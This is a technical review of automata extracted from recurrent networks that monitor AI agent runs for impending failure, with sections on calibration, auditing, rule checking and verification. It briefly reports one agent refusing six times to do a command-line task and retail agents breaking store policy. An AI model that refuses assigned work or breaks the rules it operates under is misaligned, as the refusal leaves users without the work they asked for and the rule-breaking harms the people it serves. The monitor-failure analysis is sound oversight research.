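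A second comparison, from September, also suggests that much of the warning signal is available without a detailed history. Huang and colleagues trained a network that pools all the steps so far and has no recurrent memory. Averaged over horizons, its AUPRC was higher than the GRU's by 2.4 percentage points on $\tau^2$-Bench and 1.8 on TerminalBench, but lower by 2.4 points on WebArena and 0.5 on SkillsBench. The pooled network had the full step records, while the GRU had only the events, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of memory.

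High retention on these benchmarks is therefore limited evidence about automata in general. A monitor that checks whether an agent obtained permission before each payment would depend throughout on the order of events. Although the Tomita grammars are simple, they test memory for order more severely than these benchmarks do.

### Where the rest of the AUPRC goes

An automaton can lose information at three points. The first is the projection, which reduces a full record to a few event probabilities before the GRU processes it. Huang and colleagues measured this loss by training a GRU directly on the records. This GRU did better on every benchmark, by 0.4 points of AUPRC on WebArena, 1.3 on TerminalBench, 1.4 on SkillsBench and 2.4 on $\tau^2$-Bench. Retention does not include this loss, because it compares the automaton with the GRU that takes events as input. An operator who wanted the most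 accurate monitor would choose the GRU trained on records, but would give up the events and the automaton.

The second loss comes from hardening, the step from soft events to hard ones. SkillsBench is the only benchmark on which Huang and colleagues separated this loss from the effect of merging. Hardening lowered AUPRC there by at most 0.035, and merging lowered it by between 0.03 and 0.07.

Since hardening has fairly minor drawbacks, an operator could run the GRU itself on hard events. The monitor and the automaton would then receive identical inputs, and an auditor could trace every disagreement to a particular sequence of events. Currently, the GRU may give different scores to two runs with the same hard events because their soft probabilities differ. No automaton that reads hard events can match both scores, however many states it has.

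One obvious way to reduce the loss from merging is to merge fewer nodes, which is done by raising $\eta$. Huang and colleagues call $\eta$ the merge tolerance, which is misleading because a larger value makes the test for merging stricter. It is the permitted chance that a node's true risk lies outside its range, so raising it narrows the ranges. Two nodes with 100 prefixes each can differ in estimated risk by up to 27 percentage points and still be merged when $\eta$ is 0.05, but only by up to 17 when it is 0.5. Larger values therefore produce more states.

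On SkillsBench with $H = 3$, changing $\eta$ increased the automaton's size from 10 states to 158, but the larger automaton was slightly worse at ranking prefixes and clearly worse at imitating the GRU. Its AUPRC fell from 0.506 to 0.490, and its F1 for agreement with the GRU's alerts fell from 0.862 to 0.785.

This would be impossible with unlimited data, because an automaton that makes finer distinctions can always raise the same alerts as a coarser one. With a fixed number of runs, each additional state leaves fewer prefixes for estimating the risk of the others, so the estimates and the choice of which states should raise an alert both become noisier. In the L* experiments, by contrast, more time usually produced more states and higher fidelity. L* can query the network for another label whenever it needs one, while PrefixGuard's automaton is limited to the outcomes of recorded runs.

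The best automaton in this sweep had about ten states because the recorded outcomes could not support many more. The GRU may distinguish more than ten kinds of history, and with ten times as many runs, the same procedure might well yield a larger automaton for the same network.

### Automata that never raise an alert

The number of successful runs explains why some WebArena automata never raise an alert under the 10% limit on false alarms, despite their high AUPRC.

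To set a threshold, Huang and colleagues take the successful runs in the calibration data and note the highest score that each one reaches. They sort these $n$ scores from low to high and use the one in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

as the threshold, where $\alpha$ is the permitted false-alarm rate. In these tests, the monitor raises an alert when a score exceeds the threshold. If new successful runs resemble the old ones, the expected share that trigger a false alarm is then at most $\alpha$.

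WebArena had 136 successful calibration runs. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is 137 × 0.9 rounded up, or 124, so at most 12 runs can have a score above the threshold. The GRU's scores are almost all different, so its threshold falls just below the 12 highest.

An automaton assigns the same highest score to every run that reaches its riskiest state. In the silent automata, between 15 and 62 of the 136 successful runs reached that state, so at least the top 15 places in the sorted list are tied, including position 124. The threshold therefore equals the highest risk the automaton can assign. No score can exceed it, so no alert can fire on any run, successful or failed.

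With a slightly lower threshold, the false-alarm rate on the calibration runs would rise from zero to between 11% and 46%. In the mildest case, the automaton exceeds the limit by three runs, and a slightly larger calibration set or a looser limit might have produced a working monitor. In the worst case, almost half of all successful runs pass through the state meant to signal danger.

Such an automaton can have a high AUPRC because most WebArena runs fail. In the data for the May version, only 7.9% succeeded, which would be 79 successes and 921 failures in 1,000 runs. Suppose 46% of the successes (about 36 runs) and 90% of the failures (about 829) reach the riskiest state. Then 96% of the runs that reach it are failures. Precision is high because successes are rare, and high precision raises AUPRC. The false-alarm rate is calculated only among successful runs, so the large number of failures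 doesn't lower it.

The GRU's alerts also worked poorly on WebArena. In the May version, its AUPRC there was 0.900, the highest of the four benchmarks, but with a 10% limit it caught only 29% of failed runs, compared with at least 95% on the other three. Fewer than 1% of failed runs triggered an alert before the last few steps. Successful and failed runs on WebArena evidently look alike for much of their length. Merging makes the problem worse by removing the small score differences that the GRU's few alerts depend on.

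A partial remedy is to have the automaton alert in the states where the GRU alerts most often, as Huang and colleagues do when they measure alert agreement. An automaton that would otherwise raise no alerts can then reproduce many of the GRU's alerts, because tied risk values no longer matter. The ten-state automaton reached its F1 of 0.862 on SkillsBench this way.

With an F1 of 0.862, neither precision nor recall can average below about 0.76, the value one would have if the other were perfect. At worst, the automaton either misses about a quarter of the prefixes on which the GRU alerts, or raises about a quarter of its own alerts on prefixes where the GRU does not. For the automaton with 158 states, the lower limit for precision and recall is about 0.65.

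Much of this agreement depends on dropping the limit on false alarms, so the automaton may alert on more successful runs than the GRU. If the selection for WebArena includes the riskiest state, the automaton will alert on at least 15 to 62 of the successful calibration runs, while the GRU alerts on no more than 12. This difference may barely affect alert precision, which pools all prefixes, most of them from failed runs.

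An auditor can still use the selected states to see which histories tend to accompany the network's alerts, even though extra alerts on successful runs are a nuisance. The choice is harder for an operator who wants to replace the GRU with the automaton, because with its own threshold the automaton may stay within the false-alarm limit but never issue a warning. Using the selected states does produce warnings, but the operator has to measure the false-alarm rate separately.

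## What can an auditor learn from the automaton, and when does it mislead?

An operator may keep the network in service and use its automaton only for investigation. An auditor can then follow individual runs through a short list of states and search for broken rules. The results depend on which histories the extraction merged into each state, so the auditor still needs the original logs, and sometimes the network, to confirm them.

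### Replaying a run

Huang and colleagues replayed two phone-support runs. The state paths show where the runs diverge, but an auditor needs the logs to see why. The failed agent left the phone on a 2G network and never restored picture messaging, while the successful agent switched the phone to 4G/5G.

The failed run entered an alert state at step 13. That state has a risk of 0.965, meaning that roughly 96.5% of the calibration prefixes in it came from runs that failed within three more steps. This run lasted another seven steps, so the alert was a false positive by the monitor's definition, although an operator would probably have welcomed it. The definition concerns only how close a run is to failing, so a high-risk state doesn't show that the latest action was wrong.

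The automaton's path may also fail to show an auditor why the network alerted. In a 96-step run in which an agent translated a program from Python to Scala, the GRU first alerted at step 3. The automaton, one of those with no usable threshold, never alerted, and its path reached the highest-risk state at step 83.

Alert timing can change with the random seed used in training. On another failed phone-support run, automata from three seeds first alerted at steps 13, 12 and 13. On a command-line task where an agent refused six times to do the work, two automata alerted at step 1 and the third only when the run ended. Each seed produces a different network with its own event types, so these differences aren't necessarily extraction errors. But an explanation that depends on the seed is weak evidence about why the agent failed.

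Huang and colleagues also reviewed 500 failed runs, 125 from each benchmark. AI agents read each log alongside its path and looked for five patterns of failure. The agents found at least one of these patterns in 224 runs and only other problems in 129. They could not assess the remaining 147, 87 of which came from SkillsBench. For each pattern, they recorded how it appeared in the automaton's graph of states and transitions.

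| Pattern | Runs | Loop or cycle | Move to another state | Not separated by the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated repairs that did not work | 119 | 65 | 51 | 3 |
| Ignored corrective feedback | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeated misuse of a tool | 23 | 17 | 0 | 6 |
| Partial progress | 113 | 0 | 43 | 70 |
| Exit with a known problem unresolved | 160 | 21 | 101 | 38 |

Repetition usually shows up in the graph, because an agent that repeats itself tends to stay in one state or circle among a few. Partial progress means that the agent fixed one problem while another necessary condition remained unmet. In 70 of the 113 cases of partial progress, the graph did not separate the conditions, so the reviewers had to rely on the log. The merging rule makes this likely, because two runs that lack different conditions can have the same risk, which leaves the algorithm no basis for separating them.

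A loop in the graph may not have caused the failure either. In 16 of the 23 cases of tool misuse, the agent later recovered. The review also covered only failed runs, so it doesn't show whether the same loops are rarer in successful ones. The reviewers had the logs throughout, so we can't tell how much the graph helped them.

### Combining the automaton with a rule

An auditor can have a program search all paths through the extracted automaton for violations of a rule, instead of reading them one by one. One rule that Huang and colleagues tested requires an agent to check the result of a change before making another. An automaton for this rule has three states: "ready", "awaiting a check" and "violated". A change moves it from "ready" to "awaiting a check", and a check moves it back. A second change before the check moves it to "violated", where it stays.

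The product of the two automata reads each event with both at once. Its states are pairs $(s, u)$, where $s$ is a state of the extracted automaton and $u$ a state of the rule automaton. If $\delta$ and $\Delta$ are their transition functions, an event $z$ leads to

$$(s, u) \xrightarrow{\;z\;} \bigl(\delta(s, z),\ \Delta(u, z)\bigr)$$

If none of the reachable pairs contains "violated", no path through the extracted automaton breaks the rule. Searching the pairs this way is a simple form of model checking.

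The product can also improve the extracted automaton by separating histories that merging had combined. Huang and colleagues took one state of the $\tau^2$-Bench automaton, with a risk of 0.138, and split it by the state of the rule automaton. The risk was then 0.098 for "ready", 0.158 for "awaiting a check" and 0.308 for "violated". Scoring prefixes with the pairs of states raised the AUPRC from 0.457 to 0.510, excluding each run's final step. The benefit depends on the rule. On TerminalBench, a rule against two consecutive warnings about output format raised the AUPRC only from 0.179 to 0.181.

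### What the learned symbols mean

The rule refers to changes and checks, but the automaton reads numbered event types. Huang and colleagues assigned these types to classes by hand, and one violation they describe shows how misleading such labels can be. The table lists the first six tool calls of the run with that violation.

| Step | Tool call | Event type | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reset APN settings | 0 | other |
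| 2 | reboot device | 5 | change |
| 3 | toggle data | 12 | other |
| 4 | enable roaming | 10 | other |
| 5 | can send MMS? | 5 | change |
| 6 | check Wi-Fi calling status | 0 | other |

Judging by the names of the tools, the agent made four changes in a row and then two checks, so it broke the rule at step 2. The product records the violation at step 5, when the agent checked whether the phone could send picture messages. That check has the same event type as rebooting the phone, so the rule automaton counts it as a second change. An auditor who relied on the product would find a real violation but place it at the wrong step.

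Huang and colleagues point out that these two operations share an event type, which is unsurprising because the event types were trained only to help predict failure. The event type numbers can also change meaning between training runs, so the auditor has to relabel the event types after every retraining. It is safer to write rules in terms of the recorded tool calls.

### Five rules for retail agents

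Huang and colleagues took this approach with 359 customer-service runs from the retail part of $\tau^2$-Bench, in which four agents had attempted 114 tasks. Of these runs, 265 succeeded and 94 failed. The team kept the automaton unchanged, attached the facts of the recorded tool calls to its transitions, and then combined it with automata for five rules.

| Rule | Successful runs that broke it | Failed runs that broke it |
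|---|---|---|
| The order's status permits the operation | 12 | 11 |
| Replacement lists match in length, and a modification changes the item | 3 | 4 |
| The requested quantity does not exceed that in the order | 0 | 1 |
| The replacement is an available variant of the same product | 1 | 1 |
| The refund goes to the original payment method or the customer's gift card | 6 | 3 |
| **At least one of the five** | **21** | **19** |

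About 8% of successful runs and 20% of failed ones broke a rule. This difference is weak evidence that the rules predict failure in general, because Huang and colleagues derived them from the 94 failures and then applied them to the same runs. They also narrowed the rule on replacement lists after finding a legitimate exception.

The violations in successful runs are more informative because the benchmark had passed those runs. Such a violation can be an attempt that the shop's software rejected, which does not harm the order. But in five of the 21 successful runs, the software never rejected a request, so the agent could do something that the written policy forbids.

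In one task, a customer wanted to return a hose and a backpack and exchange a pair of boots, and preferred the exchange if only one request was possible. The failed agent submitted the return first, which changed the order's status, so the software rejected the exchange at the next step. The successful agent exchanged the boots first, and the software later rejected its return. Both agents were in the same state of the extracted automaton when they broke the rule about order status. The product adds the rule automaton's record of which request came first, but it omits the customer's stated preference, which alone explains why one run failed.

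### Paths that never happened

Merging states can create violations that no agent committed. Suppose one run submits a return and then ends, while another looks up an order and then exchanges an item. If the automaton is in the same state after the return as after the lookup, it also contains a path with an exchange after a return. That path breaks the rule about order status, although neither run broke it.

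All five products contained violations, so Huang and colleagues checked each violation against the original log before counting it. The 21 and 19 runs in the table are those that passed.

An auditor might ask why the extracted automaton is needed at all, since the rule automata can read the logs directly. Huang and colleagues checked their results this way, and separately compiled rule automata reproduced all 1,575 decisions on individual tool calls and all 1,795 verdicts on whole runs. The counts in the table therefore don't depend on the extracted automaton.

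The automaton also does not improve forecasts of how often agents will break a rule. The product's predicted violation rate equals the rate in the calibration runs by construction, so counting violations in those runs would give the same forecast. For the rule about changes and checks, the product predicted violations in 15.2% of runs, and 16.1% of test runs had one.

A better reason to use the product is that some of the invented paths may be possible. An auditor could build a test task from the path on which an exchange follows a return and see whether an agent takes that path. Huang and colleagues used the logs to discard such paths and did not test whether agents would follow them. The product also links violations to risk, as in the state whose risk ranged from 0.098 to 0.308. But applying the rules to the logs is a simpler way to find violations in past runs, and it avoids the false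 ones.

A search that finds no violation would be weak evidence that future runs will follow the rules. The products for the retail rules contain only transitions from recorded runs, with the tool-call facts recorded at the time, and a new run can always include a request that no earlier agent made.

### From the automaton to the network

The retail rules concern the agents, not the GRU that monitors them. An auditor may also want to know whether a network itself satisfies a rule. A proof about the extracted automaton holds for the network only where the two agree. Most automata extracted from the shopping-website LSTM satisfied a rule that the network violated.

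*Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Yovine and Visca, 2021) shows what a proof about the automaton establishes about the network. Suppose that the automaton accepts no forbidden string, and that a random test has shown, with confidence $1-\delta$, that it disagrees with the network on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of strings. Every forbidden string that the network accepts is then a disagreement, so these strings also make up at most $\varepsilon$ of the total. Violations are still possible, and a rare one may be the one that matters most. If the automaton accepts a forbidden string, the auditor must run that string on the network, because the network may reject it.

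Mayr and colleagues therefore prefer their on-the-fly method, which learns an automaton only for the violations. If this automaton accepts any string, the network certainly breaks the rule, because L* makes a state accepting only after finding a violation that reaches it. If the automaton accepts no string, violations are probably rare, with the same limit $\varepsilon$ as before. The method only needs to test whether individual strings obey the rule, so it also works for rules that no finite automaton can express, such as balanced brackets.

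Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, keep an automaton for the whole network but use the rule to decide where to refine it. They write the rule as an automaton $S$ that accepts every permitted string, and proceed as follows:

1. Let L* propose an automaton $A$ for the network.
2. Check whether $A$ accepts any string that $S$ rejects. This is easy, because both are finite.
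3. If it does, run that string on the network. If the network accepts it too, report a violation. Otherwise, give the string to L* as a counterexample and start again.
4. If $A$ obeys the rule, draw random strings and look for one that the network accepts and $A$ rejects. If there is one, give it to L* and start again.
5. If there is none, report that the network satisfies the rule, with a stated probability of error.

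The last two steps look for disagreements in only one direction. Write $L(N)$ for the set of strings that the network accepts, and $L(A)$ and $L(S)$ for those that the automata accept. The network obeys the rule if

$$L(N) \subseteq L(A) \subseteq L(S)$$

The automaton may therefore accept permitted strings that the network rejects without affecting the conclusion, so high fidelity isn't necessary here. Comparing the network with $A$ is also at least as sensitive as testing the network directly against the rule, because $A$ accepts only permitted strings and so rejects any forbidden string that the network accepts.

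The random test requires $\ln(2/\gamma)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ strings, where $\gamma$ is the permitted chance of error. With $\varepsilon$ at 1% and $\gamma$ at 5%, this is about 18,400 strings, whereas a single clean test needs 300 by the formula given earlier.

An auditor can use loops in the automaton to find families of violations. Suppose the automaton accepts a sequence in which a customer empties the cart, views a product and then buys, and it has a loop on viewing a product. The auditor can repeat that action two, ten or fifty times and run each version on the network. If the network accepts them all, the error is systematic rather than limited to one string. Khmelnitsky and colleagues report that combining learning and checking in this way has advantages over both random testing alone and extracting an automaton and then checking it.

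An unfaithful automaton can waste the auditor's time, but it can't make this procedure report a false violation, because the procedure reports only strings that the network has accepted. An unfaithful automaton can still lead the auditor to miss a violation, since the final "satisfied" verdict depends on random strings.

Other methods analyze the network without extracting an automaton, so their results apply to the network itself but don't give the auditor a table to read. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, look for conditions that hold at every step and use them to reduce a question about a recurrent network to simpler questions about networks without recurrence. Khmelnitsky and colleagues note that this approach checks a property only over a limited period. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural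 Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, certify that small changes to an input leave the network's answer unchanged. Their approximations become less precise as errors accumulate from step to step, so they refine the approximations at the steps that matter most.

### Robustness tests

A robustness test looks for small changes to an input that wrongly change the network's answer. A tester can usually assume that a tiny change to an image leaves the correct answer the same, but changing one symbol in a string may change it, so the tester needs a way to decide which edits preserve the correct answer. In their paper on verification, Wang and colleagues use a finite automaton for this. They take a string that the network classifies correctly and generate every string that differs from it by one inserted, deleted or substituted symbol. They keep the strings that the automaton puts in the same class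 as the original and check whether the network classifies any of them differently.

The test used strings of 200 symbols for Tomita grammars 3, 4 and 7. It left out the other grammars because almost any edit turns one of their accepted strings into a rejected one, which leaves little to test. For about 96% of the accepted strings in grammar 3, the simple recurrent network rejected the string after at least one edit that the grammar still allows. Second-order networks and MI-RNNs passed every test, and GRUs and LSTMs failed on at most 4% of strings.

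In these tests, the automaton was the correct one for the grammar. For networks whose correct automaton is unknown, Wang and colleagues suggest using an extracted one. This weakens the test considerably, because an extracted automaton that matched the network exactly would reproduce all the network's mistakes, and the test would find none of them. A less faithful automaton would produce disagreements, but some would be its own errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure then measures fidelity. To test robustness, the auditor needs a separate source of correct answers.

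Khmelnitsky and colleagues avoid this problem by treating robustness as another rule. They start with a regular set of strings that the network accepts, build an automaton for all strings within a certain number of edits, and check whether the network accepts those too. This requires no correct labels, but it assumes that every nearby string deserves the same answer. That assumption is false for parity, because flipping any one digit changes the answer.

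### Is the automaton in the network or in the method?

*Fool's Gold* (Kolen, 1994) argued that researchers could extract a finite automaton from a network that does not work like one, simply because of how they divided the space of hidden states. This objection applies to every method that divides that space.

Kolen starts from the standard definition of a state, in which two situations count as the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. The Myhill–Nerode theorem is based on this idea. Grids and k-means don't apply this definition, because they group hidden states by how close they are at one moment.

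The next premise is that states that are close now may later diverge. One of Kolen's examples is the rule $x \mapsto 4x(1-x)$, with output A if $x$ is below 0.5 and B if it is above. Sequences started at 0.300 and 0.301 give the same outputs for seven steps, but at the eighth the values are about 0.45 and 0.72, so the outputs differ. Kolen found the same behavior in a small recurrent network with three units. A thousand hidden states that began within 0.01 of a central point were producing different outputs after seven steps, and after 50 they had spread across the whole region that the network visits.

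In such a network, hidden states that start in the same cell eventually end up in different cells even when the inputs are the same, so the extracted machine looks nondeterministic although the network is deterministic. A finer grid only delays this. Kolen adds that it is very hard to distinguish a nondeterministic machine with few states from a deterministic one with many.

Kolen's last premise is that the observer's choice of regions affects what kind of machine the system seems to be. In one example, an observer watches a dot on a spinning wheel and, at regular intervals, writes "r" if the dot is on the right and "l" if it is on the left. This gives a run of r's followed by a run of l's of almost the same length, and slower wheels give longer runs. Describing the sequences from wheels of every speed requires a grammar that can match one count against another, which no finite automaton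 can do. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, describing the same wheels requires matching three counts, which takes a still more powerful type of grammar. Kolen concludes that "the researcher's bias" makes a network equivalent to a finite automaton.

The wheel is a poor analogy for a classifier because a classifier's alphabet and readout determine which strings it accepts before anyone divides up its hidden states. The resulting language has either one minimal automaton or none, whatever the observer prefers. A bad grid can produce the wrong automaton, but comparing the automaton's answers with the network's can expose the error. L* doesn't need a grid because it can work from the network's answers alone.

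The analogy fits monitors of AI agents better, because the monitors' developers choose how many event types there are, which scores count as alerts and how readily histories merge. On SkillsBench, the merge setting alone greatly changed the number of states. An auditor should therefore not treat the number of states, or the boundaries between them, as findings about the agents.

Nearby hidden states drift apart in some networks but not in others. They do in the toy parity network, for which a coarse grid gives two states and a finer one six. But the networks that Oliva and Lago-Fernández trained with noise pulled displaced hidden states back to a cluster. An auditor with access to the hidden states can test for drift by changing one slightly and comparing the outputs over many further steps. Wiles, Blair and Bodén support both sides of the debate in *Representation Beyond Finite States*,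 stating that recurrent networks can reliably represent an automaton's states as regions and can also learn languages that no finite automaton can process.

Wang and colleagues found that their k-means results depended little on the starting vector when there were enough clusters, and they present this as a direct reply to Kolen. They trained a new network for each starting vector, and every network learned a Tomita grammar. The results therefore show that extraction is repeatable when networks have learned a regular language, but they don't test whether nearby hidden states diverge within a network that has learned something else.

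Another response is to force the hidden states into a few fixed values, as Zeng and colleagues did. Kolen was unimpressed, partly because algorithms such as L* could already learn regular languages without a network. It was also unsurprising that the states formed clusters, since the design allowed no other values.

Kolen conceded that the objection hardly matters to an engineer who trains a network only to obtain an automaton and then discards the network. It does matter to an auditor, because the network stays in use. The best protection comes from methods that run every suspected violation on the network, because the violations they confirm are real even if the automaton is an artefact.

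### How much can a person read?

A program can search an automaton with thousands of states, so readability matters only when a person has to understand the table. That takes more work than the number of states implies. Huang and colleagues' automata for TerminalBench averaged about 18 states with a warning horizon of three steps, but with 32 event types, a table of that size has about 570 transitions. The reader also has to know what each event type covers and which histories each state combines, and a short label can be wrong about both, as the phone-support example showed.

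An auditor can avoid some of this work by starting from the alerts. On SkillsBench, the set of states that best reproduced the GRU's alerts contained one or two states on average, depending on the horizon. The auditor could examine the common paths into those states and ignore most of the table. In rule checks, the product for a single retail rule had up to 364 pairs of states, but a program can search them and return one short path to a violation.

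Huang and colleagues did not test any of this with human users, so their evaluation doesn't establish how many states an auditor can follow, or whether the automaton helps at all. An experiment could give one group of auditors the logs alone and another the logs with the automaton, then compare how often and how quickly each group found the cause of a failure. It should include runs on which the automaton and the network disagree, to see whether the auditors notice.

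## Is it better to learn an automaton directly or to extract another kind of model?

A developer who has not yet trained a monitor can avoid extraction by training a model with finitely many states from the start. The auditor then reads the table of the model in use, so fidelity is no longer a concern, but the model may predict failures less well than an ordinary network. An auditor who has to assess an existing network doesn't have this option but can extract a richer model than a DFA. A probabilistic model can match the network's scores with fewer states but is harder to read and check.

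### Networks with a fixed set of hidden states

Zeng and colleagues forced each hidden unit to take one of two values. Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2022), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*, let training choose the permitted hidden states instead. Their networks have $k$ additional vectors, called centroids. At each step, an ordinary cell such as a GRU computes a provisional vector $u_t$, and the network compares it with every centroid $s_i$:

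$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(u_t \cdot s_i / \tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} \exp(u_t \cdot s_j / \tau)}$$

These weights add up to 1. The new hidden state is either a single centroid, drawn at random with probabilities $\alpha_i$, or the weighted average of all the centroids.

The temperature $\tau$ controls how concentrated the weights are. Suppose there are two centroids, and $u_t \cdot s_1$ exceeds $u_t \cdot s_2$ by 4. The first centroid gets 98.2% of the weight at $\tau = 1$, 99.97% at $\tau = 0.5$, and all but about one part in ten million at $\tau = 0.25$.

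Wang, Lawrence and Niepert prove two theorems about networks that, like GRUs, carry only the hidden state from one step to the next. If the network draws a single centroid at each step, it behaves exactly like a probabilistic finite automaton, because only $k$ hidden states are possible. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the randomness disappears and the network becomes equivalent to a DFA.

Their experiments used weighted averages at $\tau = 1$, where neither theorem strictly applies. They trained GRUs with 50 centroids on Tomita grammars 1 to 4 and 7, and recovered the correct minimal automaton each time. They left out grammars 5 and 6 because an ordinary GRU had not learned them within an hour. K-means extraction from GRUs had also failed on these two grammars, so the hardest cases remain untested.

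On real data, accuracy depended on keeping the transitions soft. The table gives error rates for classifying film reviews and for recognising handwritten digits one pixel at a time, using LSTMs whose gates can also read the second memory vector.

| How the network sets its hidden state | Film reviews | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| No centroids | 10.3% | 1.5% |
| Weighted average of centroids | 9.2% | 0.8% |
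| Nearly all weight on one centroid | 11.1% | 4.1% |
| Nearly all weight on one centroid, chosen with random noise | 11.0% | 6.7% |

The versions closest to an automaton were the least accurate. The theorems don't cover any of these networks, because an LSTM also carries its second memory vector from step to step. A GRU with centroids, which the theorems do cover, got 13.6% of the digits wrong.

That second vector can make a short table misleading. On balanced parentheses, an LSTM with centroids mostly used one centroid for "accept" and one for "reject", and kept the nesting depth in its second memory vector. After training on strings nested at most five deep, it misclassified 2% of strings nested 20 deep, compared with 54% for an ordinary LSTM. But an auditor who read only the centroids would see a two-state automaton and miss the depth count. Before relying on such a table, the auditor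 has to confirm that the network has no other memory.

### Automata trained by gradient descent

DeepDFA, the system of Umili and Capobianco, has no recurrent cell at all. It is a probabilistic automaton whose entries training can adjust. Its memory is a row vector $q_t$ that lists the probability of being in each state. Every symbol $a$ has a matrix $T_a$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$. Reading a string means multiplying by one matrix per symbol:

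$$q_t = q_{t-1}\,T_{x_t}, \qquad \Pr(\text{accept}) = q_t\,v$$

The column vector $v$ gives each state's probability of being an accepting state.

A DFA's transition table can be written in the same form, with a single 1 in each row of each matrix and 0 everywhere else. Gradient descent works by making small changes, so it can't adjust such a table. DeepDFA therefore allows any probabilities that add up to 1 in each row. Training starts with a temperature of 1 and multiplies it by 0.999 after each pass through the data, which pushes the entries towards 0 and 1. After training, Umili and Capobianco read the automaton at a temperature near zero, so that only the largest entry in each row remains, and then minimise it.

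Over the maximum of 200 passes, the temperature falls only to about 0.82, so most of the push towards 0 and 1 has to come from the training examples. Umili and Capobianco found this enough on their test languages, where the soft and hardened versions had the same accuracy once the temperature reached about 0.8. The user also has to set a generous maximum number of states. For a random automaton with 20 states, the best results required a maximum of at least 70.

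DeepDFA found the correct minimal automaton for all seven Tomita grammars, even when 1% of the training labels were wrong. On random automata with 30 states and three symbols, its five best runs out of ten averaged 100% accuracy and 28 states. The five best runs of L* on networks trained on the same data averaged 62% accuracy and 373 states. An exact solver, which looks for the smallest automaton consistent with every label, ran out of memory on these 30-state automata, and on all the random automata once some labels were wrong.

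These figures measure accuracy on the true language, not fidelity to the network. They are a good reason for a developer to train an automaton directly when the task is a regular language, but they don't show that the automata L* extracts describe networks badly.

### A directly trained monitor of AI agents

Huang and colleagues tried the same approach on their agent benchmarks. They kept the projection that sorts steps into event types but replaced the GRU with a relaxed automaton in the style of DeepDFA, with a risk value for each state. They trained it to predict failure within three steps, with budgets of 8, 16, 32 and 64 states and three random seeds, for a total of 48 training runs. After hardening the automaton, they re-estimated the risk values on the calibration runs.

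The table compares these automata with those built by merging prefixes of similar risk. The AUPRC columns give averages over the three seeds. The number of states is in brackets and includes the sink for merged automata. For the trained automata, each column uses whichever budget did best. "Caught" is the share of failed runs that triggered an alert, with the threshold set for a 10% false-alarm rate.

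| Benchmark | Merged: AUPRC | Trained: AUPRC | Merged: caught | Trained: caught | Trained runs with no alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 0.506 (10) | 0.426 (60) | 39% | 25% | 7 of 12 |
| $\tau^2$-Bench | 0.638 (14) | 0.538 (16) | 99.6% | 85% | 0 of 12 |
| TerminalBench | 0.398 (18) | 0.359 (63) | 96% | 31% | 6 of 12 |
| WebArena | 0.776 (24) | 0.798 (62) | 0% | 0% | 12 of 12 |

On three benchmarks, the trained automata scored 0.04 to 0.10 lower in AUPRC than the merged automata, and on WebArena they scored about 0.02 higher. Their alerts were worse by comparison than the AUPRC differences suggest. On TerminalBench, the merged automata caught three times as many failures, although the difference in AUPRC was only 0.04. Of the 48 trained automata, 25 never raised an alert because too many successful runs passed through their riskiest state, as also happened with the merged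 automata that raised no alerts on WebArena.

Hardening alone lowered the AUPRC by 0.04 to 0.11. Suppose an event leads to a safe state with probability 0.6 and to a dangerous one with probability 0.4. The soft automaton gives this history an intermediate risk, and later events can still shift the balance. The hardened automaton moves to the safe state and discards the 0.4 probability of the dangerous one. Before hardening, the vector of probabilities is a continuous memory much like a network's hidden state, so even eight states can produce very many different scores. Direct training therefore still leaves a gap, but between the soft and hardened automata instead of between the network and the automaton.

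A better training schedule might reduce it. Huang and colleagues tuned the learning rate and final temperature only at 16 states. On TerminalBench, the best automaton always appeared within the first 48 of 200 passes, and further training made the hardened version worse. But on the present evidence, an operator who wants a readable monitor should merge prefixes instead of training an automaton by gradient descent. On SkillsBench, both automata scored below the GRU's AUPRC of 0.591, the merged one by 0.085 and the trained one by 0.165.

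### Automata built from traces alone

Cho and colleagues build automata from agents' logs without using a neural network. Fixed rules convert each message in a log to the name of an action, usually the tool that the agent called. The automaton has a start state and one state per action, with a transition from each action to every action that immediately followed it in a log. They then remove transitions that occurred only once, unless they are the only way out of a state. The automata for their twelve datasets have 7 to 43 states and no sink, and each took about a tenth of a second or less to build.

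Each state records only the latest action, which makes the result easier to read than most extracted automata. But an auditor can't tell from the state whether the agent asked for approval earlier. The runs "search, edit, submit" and "edit, search, submit" also end in the same state, although Cho and colleagues write that runs with the same actions in a different order end in different states.

Their main quality measure is replay fitness. If the automaton can follow the first $k$ actions of a run before it has no matching transition, the fitness of a run of $T$ actions is

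$$\text{fitness} = \frac{k}{T}$$

averaged over all runs. A run scores 1 if every pair of neighbouring actions in it is already in the table. On held-out runs, the average was at least 0.997 for every dataset.

High fitness means that new runs consist of familiar steps. It isn't fidelity, since there is no network for the automaton to agree with, and it has almost no connection with success. Cho and colleagues measured this connection with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Fitness alone had an AUROC of about 0.50, which is chance. The automata did detect disorder, rejecting at least 99.9% of runs with shuffled actions. They were worst at detecting a single missing action, with rejection rates from 61% to 98%, which is a drawback for an auditor looking for skipped checks.

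Cho and colleagues replay each run and record how often it visits each state, the message lengths and error rates there, and how unusual its transitions are. A classifier made of many small decision trees uses these features to predict failure, with an AUROC of 0.94 on telephone support, 0.90 on WebArena and 0.80 on the coding tasks of SWE-agent. The automaton is easy to read, but the classifier is not. It is also hard to tell how much the automaton contributes. On SWE-agent, simple statistics without it reached an AUROC of 0.72, but the automaton's advantage shrank to 0.02 in a matched comparison with a fuller set of sequence features.

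Cho and colleagues also tested a monitor with two readable rules, one about how much a run repeats itself and one about how many different states it has visited. On SWE-agent, the monitor fired when runs were 32% complete on average, with a precision of 86% and a recall of 96%. But 84% of these runs fail, so these figures imply that the monitor also flagged roughly 84% of the successful runs. Its F1 of 0.904 was slightly below the 0.914 that results from flagging every run, as they acknowledge.

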